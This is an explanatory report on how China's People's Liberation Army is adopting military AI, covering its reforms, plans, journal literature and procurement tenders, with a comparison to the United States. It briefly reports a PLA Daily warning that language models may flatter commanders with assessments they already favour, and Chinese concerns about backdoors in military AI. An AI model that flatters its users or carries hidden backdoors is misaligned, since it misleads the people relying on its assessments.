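# China's early military adoption of AI and how its pace compares with that of the United States

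## China's military, its AI plans and what counts as adoption

Military adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) is the process by which armed forces turn AI research into equipment and software that ordinary units use. China and the United States both treat AI as a key to future military power, and each regards the other as its principal competitor, as the Peking University scholar Qi wrote in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026). Their progress is harder to establish, especially China's, because its armed forces publish a good deal about their goals for AI but very little about the AI they already have.

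### The PLA and its command

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state. It includes the army, the navy, the air force, a missile branch called the Rocket Force, and several newer branches. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission, a party body that also has authority over the use of nuclear weapons.

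Many of the offices that deal with AI took their present shape in reforms that began in 2015. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the main changes. The PLA set up a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber, electronic and psychological operations, then split it into an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. The office in charge of science and technology became a separate arm of the Central Military Commission. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's research institution, received orders to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting.

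By late 2025, corruption investigations had cut the commission to its smallest size in decades, according to *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* (Hope, 2025). In October 2026, party leaders promoted its only remaining general to the Politburo, the party's top governing body, ABC News reported in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts below the commission in the summer of 2026, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

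It is unclear whether the purges slow AI adoption. Someone senior has to choose a system, pay for training and take the blame if it fails, and acting officers may be reluctant to do that. Tang (2026) argues in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that the purges also have an opposite effect, because they have shown officers that disobedience is punished and so left them less room to resist a policy or comply with it only on paper.

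### From mechanization to intelligentization

PLA planners describe modernization as three phases. Mechanization means modern machinery. Informatization adds networks, information systems and data. Intelligentization, the current ambition, adds AI and other emerging technologies. For example, a patrol ship with an engine and a gun belongs to the first phase. A data link that sends the ship's radar data to headquarters belongs to the second, and software that detects unusual vessels in that data belongs to the third. The phases overlap, and China's last two five-year plans commit the PLA to pursuing all three at once.

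Most of the official dates go back to 2017. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). In October Xi told the party's 19th congress to speed up intelligentization and gave target years for the military as a whole. The 2027 date is the PLA's hundredth anniversary, and Forecast International's *Analysis of China's 15th Five-Year Plan and Its Expected Impact* (2026) treats it as the first major milestone for near-term modernization.

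| Date | Target | Source of the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Mechanization basically complete, with major progress in information technology | Xi's 2017 speech |
| 2020 | Chinese AI level with the world's advanced countries; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | 2017 AI plan |
| 2025 | Some Chinese AI leads the world; wide use in several fields, defence among them; core industry above 400 billion yuan | 2017 AI plan |
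| 2027 | The PLA's centenary goals | Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 |
| 2030 | China is the world's primary AI innovation centre; deeper use in defence; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | 2017 AI plan |
| 2035 | Military modernization basically complete | Xi's 2017 speech |
| Mid-century | "World-class" armed forces | Xi's 2017 speech |

All the money figures concern civilian industry. For defence, the State Council named purposes (command and decision-making, simulated warfare, equipment) but gave no quantities. China's legislature approved the plan for 2026–2030 in March 2026, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026). Its defence chapters include promises of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, ways to counter such forces, and better use of data, but no number of systems and no test of success. Tang infers from the repetition of older goals, such as modernizing military theory, that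 China's leaders are unhappy with progress so far. That is plausible, although Tang also notes that every five-year plan carries over unfinished work.

Outsiders therefore can't check whether the PLA is on schedule. Bresnick adds that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that definitions of "intelligentized" are deliberately vague.

### Military-civil fusion

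The PLA cannot get everything it wants from its traditional suppliers. The state-owned conglomerates that build China's ships, missiles and aircraft have struggled with the technologies that intelligentization needs, according to *China's Military AI Wish List*, another CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). China's commercial sector has become a world leader in facial recognition and a strong competitor in language models. Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing that civilian talent into military work.

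McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) summarize the idea's long history in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence companies to make civilian goods, mainly to help the economy and make the defence sector more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of defence policy. Xi's version aims to give the PLA access to civilian technology and resources, and to make the defence industry less inefficient by letting outsiders compete for contracts.

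McFaul and colleagues list subsidies, prestige and margins that can be higher than in the crowded civilian market as reasons firms take on military work. They call the newer suppliers "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership, and found that these vendors win a substantial share of the PLA's published AI contracts. Some almost certainly have undisclosed ties to the state. The products are often dual-use. JOUAV, for example, sells drones with AI software that combines data from thermal sensors. Defense One (2025) pointed out that a fishing crew with no military training could use the drones to pick out other ships at night, well beyond the horizon.

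The phrase itself is going out of use. Hope notes that it appeared in neither the 2021–2025 plan nor the party's recommendations for the next one, which refer instead to an integrated "national strategic system and capabilities". McFaul and colleagues also find it used less in public, but think the goals for the defence sector remain the same.

Results have lagged behind the ambition. Tang recounts that in 2019 the PLA's own newspaper warned that civilian participation was slow or even stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still simplifying the certificates that firms need. The 2026 plan adds "green channels", fast routes for particular civilian technologies. Tang reads these as a sign that the ordinary route still has obstacles, which seems right, since there would be little need for a faster route if the ordinary one worked well. Many PLA tenders also exclude firms less than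 three years old, so some of the most inventive companies cannot bid.

### What counts as military AI

The label covers very different kinds of software:

- Image recognition finds and names objects in photographs, video or radar returns. Similar methods work on sonar.
- Route planning picks a path for a drone or a supply convoy around weather, terrain and enemy defences.
- Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can translate documents, condense news reports and answer questions from staff officers.
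- Drone coordination divides a task among many aircraft, which have to share information and keep out of one another's way.
- Decision-support systems combine several of these and propose options to a commander, who decides.

AI can also do routine but useful work, such as predicting when an engine will need repair. Some of these tasks predate the current AI boom, and route planning in particular can be done with conventional mathematics.

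Any count of "military AI" therefore depends on how broadly the term is defined. The CSET researchers use a broad definition. They count a purchase as AI-related if it may involve developing or deploying AI-enabled systems, if it is hardware that could carry or support them (such as an autonomous vehicle or a specialized chip), or if it involves collecting, processing or labelling data. They exclude medical systems. There is a good argument for this breadth, because AI needs data and chips, and a military that buys them may be preparing to use more AI. But it also produces many borderline cases. Several tenders for satellite tracking asked for an "algorithm", and Probasco and colleagues included them even though they could not tell whether the PLA meant AI or plain orbital mechanics.

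If a naval base buys cameras, a server, a year of image labelling and a recognition model, all four might count as AI purchases under a broad definition. Only the model would count under a narrow definition limited to software that has learned from data. Someone who counts only AI that units already use would record zero until the base has the model running.

### The stages of adoption

An idea becomes a working capability in seven stages: research, request, contract, delivery, trial, fielding and routine use. Militaries sometimes skip a stage or go back to one, and a project can fail at any of them. The example below follows an imaginary but typical tool for recognizing ships. The PLA wants such tools. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to find, identify and track vessels, often by combining several sensors, and they consider this critical for the PLA Navy in any war over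 Taiwan.

A system for identifying ships in satellite pictures starts as research. Engineers at a university gather thousands of pictures, and people draw a box around each vessel and label it as a tanker, a ferry or a destroyer. The engineers then train a neural network, a process that adjusts its internal numbers until its boxes and labels match the human ones. The network gets 94 out of 100 right on pictures not used in training, and the engineers publish the results.

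A naval unit that watches a stretch of coast wants something similar, so it publishes a request for proposals (RFP), a document that describes the product and invites bids. The unit asks for software that can also read radar images, since radar works through cloud. The software should check each ship in the images against signals from the Automatic Identification System, the radio system most vessels use to broadcast their position, because a ship that appears in an image but sends no signal deserves a closer look. The unit allows six months, and periods of three to six months are common in the RFPs that Probasco and colleagues read.

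The company that wins the contract delivers and installs the software, and the unit checks it against the specification. A trial follows, at sea or in an exercise. There the tool may fall short of the figure of 94 because the sun glares off the water, the camera angle is new, a crew has draped netting over the deck, or the ship is of a type missing from the training pictures. The unit may then send the tool back for more work or drop it.

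If the tool passes its test, the military fields it by issuing it to ordinary coastal stations and ships beyond the unit that tested it. Those stations and ships need computers that can run the tool, data links, instruction for users, and someone to retrain the model when new ships appear. Routine use comes last, when officers on watch consult the tool every shift, know its usual mistakes, and act on what it shows them.

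Each stage leaves a different public trace, or none.

| Stage | Usual public trace | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Journal article | Whether any unit wants the tool |
| Request | RFP | Whether any firm can supply it |
| Contract | Award notice with the winner's name, often with the price | Whether the product arrives and works |
| Delivery | Usually none | Whether the unit accepted it |
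| Trial | Sometimes a state media report on an exercise | Error rates, and how far the exercise followed a script |
| Fielding | Usually none for software; photographs or parades for vehicles and weapons | How many units have it, and how well they can use it |
| Routine use | Combat record, if there is a war | In peacetime, nearly everything |

Most of the evidence concerns the early stages of adoption. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their RFPs whether the PLA got workable products and adopted them, or how well any product performs. Even this early evidence is incomplete, because it excludes classified tenders. The RFPs in that study have also since gone offline, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

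McFaul and colleagues note that a firm that carries out a public contract well may gain access to invitation-only work, which is not publicly announced. A lack of further notices after an award could therefore follow either a failed project or a very good one. Software is also harder to track than ships, because satellites can photograph a new destroyer in its shipyard but not a recognition model stored on a server. China has no recent combat record to examine either, since it last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam.

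American forces keep plenty of secrets too, but far more of their record is public. Congress publishes defence budgets, auditors criticize late or faulty programmes by name, and the Pentagon has published its policy on autonomous weapons, which Qi describes as requiring senior review of certain systems before development and again before fielding. This difference can bias a comparison in either direction. The PLA can look better than it should because American failures tend to become public and Chinese ones mostly don't. It can also look worse, since American successes are publicized while a Chinese tool could be in daily use without any foreigner knowing. Bresnick, who read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI, thought it difficult to establish where each military stands, let alone to compare the two directly. A fair comparison must at least compare systems at the same stage, such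 as those units already use or those still out to tender.

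## What Chinese military journals and leaders say about AI

Outsiders can read more about research than about any other stage of adoption because Chinese officers and engineers publish so much. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 2,513 articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems in the 2025 issues of PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, up from 967 in 2018.

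The main recent study of the specialist journals is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND. It reviews more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals, including *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Acta Automatica Sinica*, as well as PLA Daily commentary, state television reports and public statements by senior officers. The researchers added journals to their list as they worked, choosing ones in which PLA-affiliated authors often publish on AI. Many journals don't put full texts online, so the researchers had only an abstract or summary for some articles.

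### What the authors want AI to do

Much of this research concerns the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. It includes work on spotting small targets from drones, recognizing what an enemy radar is doing, tracking ships, and guiding missiles. Four researchers at the Air Force Engineering University tried to predict what an unmanned aircraft intends to do, because a unit that mistakes a decoy for an attacker wastes a missile on it.

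Officers writing in PLA Daily are more ambitious. Two from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described a system rather like a taxi app. Headquarters would issue a live list of targets without choosing the weapons in advance. Software would estimate which weapons could hit each target and how much damage they would do, then assign the strikes itself.

Many papers study how drones in a swarm can plan paths, keep formation and divide up targets. Others look for ways to send more data over radio links with less delay, because the drones must communicate to coordinate. Fewer papers cover logistics. These propose using AI to run warehouses, forecast how much fuel aircraft will need and predict when parts will fail. Some describe humanoid robots that would carry 3D printers and make spare parts on the battlefield, though the same papers list power supply,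 motion control and unreliable algorithms as obstacles.

The amount written about a military application of AI is a poor guide to how much it is used. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies. They found only conceptual discussion of faster kill chains and cooperating drones, although these are the subjects of far more research. In January 2026, after the review period, state television showed researchers testing swarm software on real drones, but this was still a trial. Secrecy may explain part of the gap, since a smart warehouse is much safer to publicize than a targeting system.

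PLA Daily's theory pages give more attention to command. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, covers all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper ran in 2023. Takagi counted 132 on military AI, including 40 on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing how people think, and 10 on understanding the battlefield. Some writers expected AI to advance in phases, first answering commanders' questions about past wars, then drafting whole operational plans, and finally dominating decisions in combat. One argument for the last phase was that a language model had beaten 90% of candidates in the American bar exam, so AI might also surpass most commanders. This argument is weak because a bar exam has an answer key and no opponent trying to deceive the candidate.

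The same journals also carry many warnings about runaway weapons, biased data and unintended escalation. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows AI's limits but is betting on it anyway because it believes AI will create new forms of war that make some of today's problems irrelevant.

### Which obstacles have lasted

Bresnick's CSET study of 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 provides an earlier baseline. Of those articles, 59 discussed barriers to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The remaining 11 mostly gave no affiliation.

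| Obstacle | Articles of 2020–2022 (Bresnick) | Articles of 2024–2025 (Wang and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Little combat data, some records still on paper, poor sharing between services | Still scarce, especially underwater and for complex air combat |
| Communications | Low bandwidth, delays, jamming | Much the same |
| Network security | Enemies could tamper with data and algorithms | Backdoors, malicious code, attacks on computing centres and power plants |
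| Trust | AI is hard to explain, predict and control | Invented answers, and errors too strange for a human to anticipate |
| Sensors | Chinese products well below the best foreign ones | A minor theme, mainly underwater |
| Standards and testing | Among the most serious gaps | A minor theme |
| Skilled people | Outside the study's scope | A main worry |

Data is the clearest example of a lasting problem. The earlier authors complained that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system that learns from them may behave differently in war. The later authors still propose many of the same remedies, such as simulated data and methods that learn from small samples. Wang and colleagues think the best source of data would be using AI systems in exercises or combat, which means the PLA may have to field imperfect systems to improve them.

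The articles Bresnick reviewed already raised workforce issues, but Bresnick chose not to analyse them. Later writers want standard courses, libraries of worked examples and incentives for talented staff. One group suggests lending PLA personnel to large civilian construction projects that use AI to gain practical experience.

Concern about standards and testing seems to have faded. In the earlier articles, experts complained that equipment was being developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions" and pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation. The PLA may have made progress since then. A more mundane explanation is that researchers writing technical papers usually present a solution to a narrow problem and have little reason to criticize how the institution tests its equipment.

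The choice of sources matters even more for escalation, the danger that a crisis or small war grows into a larger one. Wang and colleagues found little on it and list it among the PLA's possible blind spots, but most of the writers cited in Bresnick's study feared that new technology could encourage pre-emptive strikes and make crises harder to control. Bresnick had searched for articles that paired AI with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", while RAND's list consists largely of engineering journals. Takagi found warnings about escalation in PLA Daily in 2023, and *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the New York Times reviewed over 100 Chinese studies on AI and the survival of China's nuclear missiles. The difference between Wang's and Bresnick's findings is therefore weak evidence that Chinese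 experts have stopped worrying about escalation.

Most of Bresnick's experts also believed that the United States was ahead in military AI. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. These opinions are at least four years old, and researchers who want more funding have a reason to stress how far behind China is.

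### What Xi and PLA Daily said in 2026

On July 30, 2026, Xi led a Politburo study session on military modernization. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the network information system, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also asked for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions, better supervision of major projects, and absolute party leadership over the armed forces.

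The speech is good evidence of China's priorities but gives little information about its progress. The published account doesn't give the number of systems or a date for the intelligent military system, and the word "gradually" allows for delay. The request for rigorous testing suggests that the complaints in the older journal articles are still partly valid.

*China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) describes a more specific warning, published in PLA Daily in June, about models that flatter their users. Developers often train language models on human feedback, and people tend to reward answers they agree with. A commander who already favours an attack might then get an assessment that supports it and leaves out the alternatives. The PLA Daily article called this a "severe threat" as the military relies more on automated systems, and said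 that generative AI was rapidly entering command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. That last claim includes no details of units or products, so it can't establish that any system is in routine use.

The newspaper usually responds to such dangers by calling for a human to stay in charge. An article on New Year's Eve 2024 said that AI should enhance human agency and not replace it, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Lim used keyword searches to count articles that explicitly leave the final decision or responsibility with a human commander, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Much of the increase reflects the growth in AI coverage overall, since the share of AI articles with this message rose only from just under 5% to about 6%.

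Some senior officers want to automate more. In the summer of 2026 Major General Zhu, the head of a PLA engineering university, wrote in the leading journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should produce the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. The source for this is InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Other scholars in the same journal preferred tools that help commanders process information and make their own plans. The two positions are compatible if Zhu means small, rapid choices such as assigning a sensor, but not if he means the decision to attack.

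### Distrust of officers and control of information

Probasco and colleagues found that PLA units asked for decision-support systems in tenders from 2023 and 2024. One explanation is that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that it could not keep up in a fast-changing war, as Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue in Foreign Affairs' *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). They write that software that anticipates an enemy's moves could partly make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience, and that the PLA "may be tempted" to use it as an alternative to a weak officer corps. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) likewise describes wargaming software and predictive models as China's substitute for experience.

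The leaders could doubt their officers' competence or their loyalty. The evidence that they doubt competence is fairly good, because the PLA itself has a phrase for the problem, the "five incapables". Wang and colleagues explain that these are tasks officers often struggle with: judging a situation, understanding what superiors intend, making operational decisions, deploying forces and handling surprises. The case that they doubt loyalty is more speculative. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* says only that continued corruption in the senior ranks could lead the PLA to seek AI command tools to bypass disloyal officers.

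Tenders can't show whether China is buying military AI because Xi distrusts his officers. The Pentagon buys planning and targeting software too, and few people would take that as a sign that Washington distrusts its generals. Lim searched PLA Daily and found almost no support for the idea that AI should take over from commanders. Articles defended human command on operational grounds more than 20 times as often as on grounds of party control. This is useful evidence of the official position but much weaker evidence of Xi's private opinion, because the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which he chairs, and would be very unlikely to report that he had lost confidence in his officers.

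Others argue that party control would limit what such systems can do. China's rules for generative AI require it to follow "socialist core values". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China’s PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* repeats a Chinese executive's joke that the country's models cannot count to ten, because eight and nine might recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* raises the problem of intelligence analysts relying on models that developers have made to fit party ideology.

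The effect of political filters depends on the task. A filtered model can still count destroyers in a satellite image, but it may do worse at predicting how people in Taiwan would react to a blockade, because the accurate answer could be politically unwelcome. It is also unclear whether military models must keep the civilian filters. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", and suggest that the PLA may take this for granted.

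In Lim's version of the argument, officers who have seen their superiors disappear in purges may exaggerate how ready their units are. Those exaggerations would carry over into a decision-support system that uses readiness reports, supply figures and personnel records, while one that uses radar or sonar would be much less exposed. China's leaders know that false reporting happens, and military disciplinary rules from late 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". PLA Daily has run well over a hundred articles that discuss AI and data integrity together, but Lim found none that linked pressure from the purges to bad data for military AI.

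The mechanism is plausible, but Lim has no case of a false report misleading a PLA system. Fear might also make some officers more careful, as Tang argued about compliance in general. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* adds that centralized decision-making may stop the PLA from getting the full benefit of these tools. For example, a recommendation that takes ten seconds is not much help if a brigade commander then waits an hour for permission to act on it.

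Both arguments could be right. Leaders who distrust their officers have more reason to buy decision-support software, and the same distrust could make the software less reliable.

### Telling doctrine from opinion

There is no official doctrine for intelligentized warfare to consult, so analysts have to judge how much authority each text carries. Regulations and party plans carry the most, because officers have to follow them, and Xi's speeches set the direction for both. PLA Daily carries less. Lim points out that nothing appears there without institutional approval, but that approval does not turn an officer's proposals into orders. A paper in an engineering journal usually represents the views of its authors and perhaps their laboratory.

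Repetition is another clue to how much weight a statement carries. Blasko testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that official self-criticism in the PLA tends to become a set formula. Writers spell it out in full at first and later use only the short name, which outsiders may skip as propaganda. One such name, "Five incapables", carries more weight than a long, original essay by one colonel. PLA Daily has repeated every year since 2018 that the commander has final authority over AI, so this is a settled public position, while the taxi-app method of assigning strikes is so far an idea from two officers.

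Readers have to allow for the writers' motives. Academics need publications for promotion, and an officer gains little by doubting a policy that Xi has endorsed. Many ideas also come from abroad. Chinese authors write about shortening the US Air Force's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), and some of the articles Bresnick reviewed mainly describe American programmes. An article on drone swarms may therefore reflect what its author has read about the Pentagon more than what the PLA is building.

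Secrecy can make China's military AI look either less or more advanced than it is. Bresnick notes that even PLA authors may not know about the latest systems or have permission to discuss them, while self-censorship can hide failures. Because open criticism is risky, Bresnick treated a recommendation to improve something as a sign that it is currently weak. This is reasonable, but it probably overstates the number of problems, since academic papers often end by recommending more work.

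Wang and colleagues defend their choice of journals by noting that the research in them matches the PLA's stated goal of faster kill chains. This is only weak support, because researchers repeating the official line would produce the same match. Wang and colleagues also could not rank the articles by importance, as most were too recent for citations to mean much. They leave open how often ideas from the journals reach operational units, and propose comparing the articles with later exercises and deployments to find out.

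## What procurement records from 2020 to 2024 show

A tender is better evidence of what the PLA wants than a journal article, because the unit issuing it has described a need and set aside money for it. Most public analysis of the PLA's AI tenders comes from three CSET studies. One covers contracts from eight months of 2020, another covers contracts from 2023 and 2024, and the latest covers requests for proposals from the same two years.

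### How a tender study works

Chinese military units and state-owned defence firms post procurement notices online, and researchers begin by copying as many as they can. The notices include early statements of intent, requests for quotations, open tenders, award notices and cancellations. A single purchase can generate several of these, so counting notices can overstate the number of purchases.

Few of the notices concern AI. Those from 2020 covered toilet seats and ball bearings as well as complete combat drones. To find the relevant ones for *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) searched the titles of 18,354 public contract awards for 14 terms such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "learning". They got 523 matches and narrowed these to 343 contracts by hand, because "learning" also matches military education and "automatic" matches drilling equipment.

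McFaul and colleagues automated more of the work for 2023 and 2024. They used hundreds of keywords to find possible AI contracts, then tested each one in two ways. One test looked for particular words in the title, and the other used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether the notice met their definition of AI. The researchers accepted the result if the tests agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. They also used the model to extract the winner, the price and the competing bids, and checked some of its output by hand.

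Probasco and colleagues applied much the same method to RFPs and had the model translate them into English. They then reviewed a large subset themselves, with the Chinese text beside the translation. The "more than 9,000 RFPs" are therefore those that software sorted and translated, and people read fewer.

The title test is a weak point. It counts words such as "data", "server", "software" and "analysis" as signs of AI, and words such as "equipment", "maintenance" and "warehouse" as signs of something else. If a personnel office buys a data server, the title passes, and the model may well classify the contract as AI too, since the definition covers data processing. A contract for "warehouse maintenance" that includes fault-prediction software would fail the title test and be excluded unless the model detected the AI. People review only the contracts on which the two tests give different results,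 so they miss any mistake that both tests make.

Sorting contracts by purpose is harder still. Fedasiuk and colleagues assigned their 343 contracts to seven uses, then had an AI research assistant called Elicit do the same. Elicit's labels matched theirs half the time. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels, which raised agreement to 62%, and the researchers kept their own labels for the rest. The limits of 2021 software no doubt explain some of the disagreement, but some contract titles, such as "intelligent control equipment", give even a human reader little information about purpose.

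### What the 2020 contracts were for

The 2020 collection contained 66,207 records dated from 30 March to 1 December. Of these, 14,024 were confidential and 2,270 were secret, together about a quarter of the total. The researchers could count the classified notices but knew little about their contents. The 343 AI contracts made up 1.9% of the public awards.

Calling all 343 "PLA contracts" is a little misleading. The PLA's own service branches together awarded 188, about 5% of the branches' public equipment contracts. The largest single buyer was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of rockets, missiles and satellites, with 82. A CASC institute might build an algorithm it buys into a weapon for the PLA, or it might use it in a factory or a civilian satellite.

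| Use | AI contracts, 2020 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | "Drone swarm targets" for the army, about $900,000 |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | Software for processing text in several languages |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | A packaging system for bullets, $275,000 |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | A drone for detecting and jamming microwave signals, $160,000 |
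| Simulation and training | 22 | A drone simulation and training centre, $630,000 |
| Command and control | 15 | A decision-making model for battalion and company commanders |
| Target recognition | 14 | Deep-learning software for detecting targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | |

The purchases were small. The 205 contracts with a published price averaged $240,000 and totaled about $49 million. They ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform for managing drone data.

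Fedasiuk and colleagues nevertheless estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They reached this figure by taking China's official defence budget of $209 billion, assuming that about 41% of it (some $86 billion) goes on equipment, and applying the 1.9% share of contracts:

$86 billion × 0.019 ≈ $1.6 billion

The $1.6 billion estimate treats AI's 1.9% share of the number of contracts as its share of the money spent. That would be right only if the average AI contract cost as much as the average equipment contract. A $240,000 software job counts as one contract, as would a far more expensive radar or aircraft. Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a floor because large AI projects are probably classified. They may be right about that, but the public data can't establish a floor, because the method overstates spending if AI contracts cost less than average.

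The study estimated that Chinese spending was roughly equal to American spending, but the South China Morning Post reported that China could be spending "as much or even more". The article also said that only 22 of the 273 known suppliers were free of US Commerce Department restrictions, when the study had found that only 22 were on any of three American restriction lists.

### Who won the contracts of 2023 and 2024

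McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, of which 2,090 included a price. The disclosed prices totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract. The notices listed 3,789 bidders and 1,560 winners.

The researchers credited contracts won by subsidiaries to their parent organizations. They then looked up the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts and divided them into nontraditional vendors, research institutions and state-owned firms.

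| | Repeat winners | Share of repeat winners | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 72% | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 16% | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| State-owned firms | 40 | 12% | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |

(The study's averages imply the figure of about 410.)

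Nontraditional vendors made up 72% of the organizations and won the most contracts, but state-owned firms received 63% of the disclosed money. People can cite the first figure as evidence that private companies now supply the PLA's AI, or the second as evidence that little has changed. Both figures exclude the 1,222 organizations that won only one contract, which together took more than 40% of all contracts and which nobody has classified.

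Eleven of the top fifteen contract winners were state-owned firms or defence-linked research institutions. The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes military radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, worth $19.8 million. Another 114 went to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the military.

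Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20 contracts. These included a speech translation system and a decision-support system. Until 2021 the company was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a voice-recognition firm that played a key role in government surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet, and iFlytek executives appear to have remained its ultimate owners. It counts as nontraditional because it does not report state ownership, but a vendor can meet that criterion without being independent of the state.

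Sichuan Tengden shows how much the PLA's supplier base has changed and how blurred the line between state-owned and private suppliers is. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and two regional governments soon invested heavily in it. Tengden then sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe Tengden as one of the first known firms outside the state-owned sector to supply the PLA with a complete military system.

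Most other nontraditional vendors are smaller and more specialized. Some sell image processing or drone control software, and others sell virtual training systems. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, 73 of them between 2015 and 2017. The timing fits both Xi's push for military-civil fusion and the general boom in Chinese technology, and McFaul and colleagues don't claim to know which mattered more.

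Civilian universities also won contracts for work with fairly clear military uses. Tsinghua University, for example, won a contract for software that generates virtual targets to fool or test a drone's AI. East China Normal University won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their defence links, had listed East China Normal as low risk.

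McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61% of the contracts they bid for, while state-owned firms won 63%. The researchers say this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample includes only organizations that had already won at least twice, which leaves out small companies that bid many times and never won. The notices also list no more than three bidders, so many losing bids are missing.

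### What units asked for

Requests for proposals (RFPs) describe the product in more detail than award notices do. Probasco and colleagues concentrated on RFPs related to command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most robots, vehicles and chips for later studies.

Many of the decision-support requests were for software that would collect news, social media and business data, map world events and predict unrest or political tension. One RFP called for software to sort past events by time, place and circumstances and then forecast "the future direction of such events". Other requests were for combat uses, including a system to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location and a shared "tactical cloud" linking reconnaissance to supporting fire.

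One of the most striking RFPs in the study was for the ability to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. How difficult that would be depends on details missing from the published description. Sending 80 drones along preplanned routes is much easier than having them divide up targets while an enemy jams their radios.

At sea, the PLA wanted to find submarines as well as surface ships. It issued RFPs for AI that could recognize submarines from sonar, make 3D images of small underwater objects, or help torpedoes home in on a target.

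The PLA also made many requests for data about the ocean, such as background noise, salinity, temperature and currents. These matter because sound bends as it passes between layers of water at different temperatures, so how easily a submarine can be heard depends on where it is. A map of normal conditions also makes unusual sounds easier to notice. The same data is useful for fishing, weather forecasting and marine research. Probasco and colleagues assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the customer, which is reasonable but can't be checked for each request.

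For space, units wanted algorithms to determine a satellite's orbit, detect changes in it and estimate what the satellite carries. One idea was to use satellites in low orbit to watch those in higher orbits. An adversary could use such tools to prepare an attack, but any satellite operator needs some of them to avoid collisions. The Chinese word for "target" adds to the uncertainty about their purpose because it can also mean an object that a camera or sensor has detected. The space RFPs were shorter than most, so they gave less context for interpreting the word.

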